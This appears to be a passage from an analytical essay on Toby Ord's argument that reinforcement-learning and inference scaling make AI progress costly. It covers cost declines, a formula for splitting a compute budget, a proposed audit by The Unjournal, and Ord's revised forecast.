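That criticism is fair. The evidence that RL gains are expensive to use is much stronger than the evidence that RL is nearly finished. Ord still expected a slowdown, but said his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress.

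They continued to disagree about how much more RL could deliver, and neither had data on it. The commenter expected the next thousandfold increase to help at least as much as the last one, but admitted it wasn't clear how far RL raises the plateau.

They also disagreed about whether customers would pay. Ord estimated that many subscribers pay about $1 a day. A GPT-sized improvement from 1,000 times the inference would then cost each of them $1,000 a day, and he thought few people would pay more than about $10 in the near future. Using Jones's rate would lower the cost to $225, still far above $10. The commenter replied that models able to do longer tasks would be worth far more to their users. Ord allowed that some industries, perhaps including software, might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much, but he was sceptical.

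Epoch AI answers that the cost doesn't stay high. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At that pace, a 1,000-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in three to four years. Ord assumed a slower decline of about 3 times a year, so the same drop would take six years. Epoch AI warns that its trend could slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that copy larger ones. The disagreement over cost is partly about timing, because Ord is describing what the best model costs when it comes out, while Epoch AI is describing what the same ability costs a few years later.

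### A smaller use for the ratio

The slope ratio is more useful for deciding how to divide a budget, because that requires only that the trade between RL and inference holds for small changes around current spending. Epoch AI worked out the split between training and inference that minimises total compute for a given performance. If a developer can replace β orders of magnitude of training with α orders of magnitude of inference, then

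training share = α / (α + β)

At Ord's rate, a 100-fold increase in RL compute helps as much as a 10-fold increase in inference compute, so α is 1 and β is 2. RL should then get a third of the total compute and inference two thirds, counting every answer the model will ever give. This split is much less dramatic than 10,000 against 100, although it follows from the same ratio. It is also much less sensitive to error, since slope ratios from 0.45 to 0.65 give RL between 31% and 39% of the total.

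Ord did a similar calculation in the forum thread and concluded that RL should grow by half as many orders of magnitude as inference, which would make RL an ever smaller part of the budget. This looks like a mistake. The return on the next unit of compute is proportional to the slope divided by the compute already used, so the returns on RL and inference are equal when RL compute is half of inference compute, whatever the size of the budget. Both should therefore grow by the same factor.

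However, the formula needs the gain from RL at a fixed answer length. If longer answers produced most of the rise in o1's training panel, as Ord's comparison of the Claude models would suggest, RL's share falls to between 5% and 17%, though it still doesn't shrink towards zero as budgets grow.

### Has anyone audited the estimate?

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, considered evaluating Ord's argument. Its discussion page from April, *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), states that "no independent quantitative audit of his chain exists yet". The page also misdescribes Ord's claim, which shows why an audit would help. It describes him as inferring that RL is roughly 10^6 times less efficient than pre-training, but he claims that a 1,000,000x increase in RL would match a 100x increase in pre-training. This means that RL must be scaled up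 by three times as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, rather than by a fixed factor of a million.

In The Unjournal's *Response Synthesis* (2026), generated in June, one person consulted thought the moment had passed, while another saw a chance to be first. Ord declined to take part but said he would be glad to see more formal work, since his own consisted of "very quick analyses". The Unjournal had not yet decided whether to go ahead. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis came out two months later, but its purpose was to test proposed legal limits on training compute, and it checks only the middle step of Ord's estimate.

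### How Ord's forecast changed

In the October 2025 essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from 10 times as much RL, before cheap scaling ended. In the Oxford version, written the next month, he allowed for "another jump or two", from 10 or 100 times as much. In the last line, he also softened his claim that we "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to "may be losing". He had already conceded in the forum thread that the original sentence came across more strongly than he meant.

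Whether a second jump would be cheap depends on how much RL a developer already does.

| RL compute now, relative to pre-training | Total training cost after 10x more RL | After 100x more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1x | 2x |
| 10% | 1.8x | 10x |
| 100% | 5.5x | 50x |

Ord cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 that suggests the model's RL had reached the level in the bottom row. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. If so, his revised forecast is a little optimistic, because a hundredfold increase takes little extra compute only for a developer in the top row.

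By April 2026, Ord described his prediction as an appreciable slowing of progress from 2027 onwards. In his reply to the Unjournal that month, he estimated that growth in compute had supplied about 60% of the speed of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that about half of that contribution was going away. Progress would then continue at around 70% of its earlier speed, unless better algorithms, data or training tasks, or AI systems improving themselves, made up the difference.
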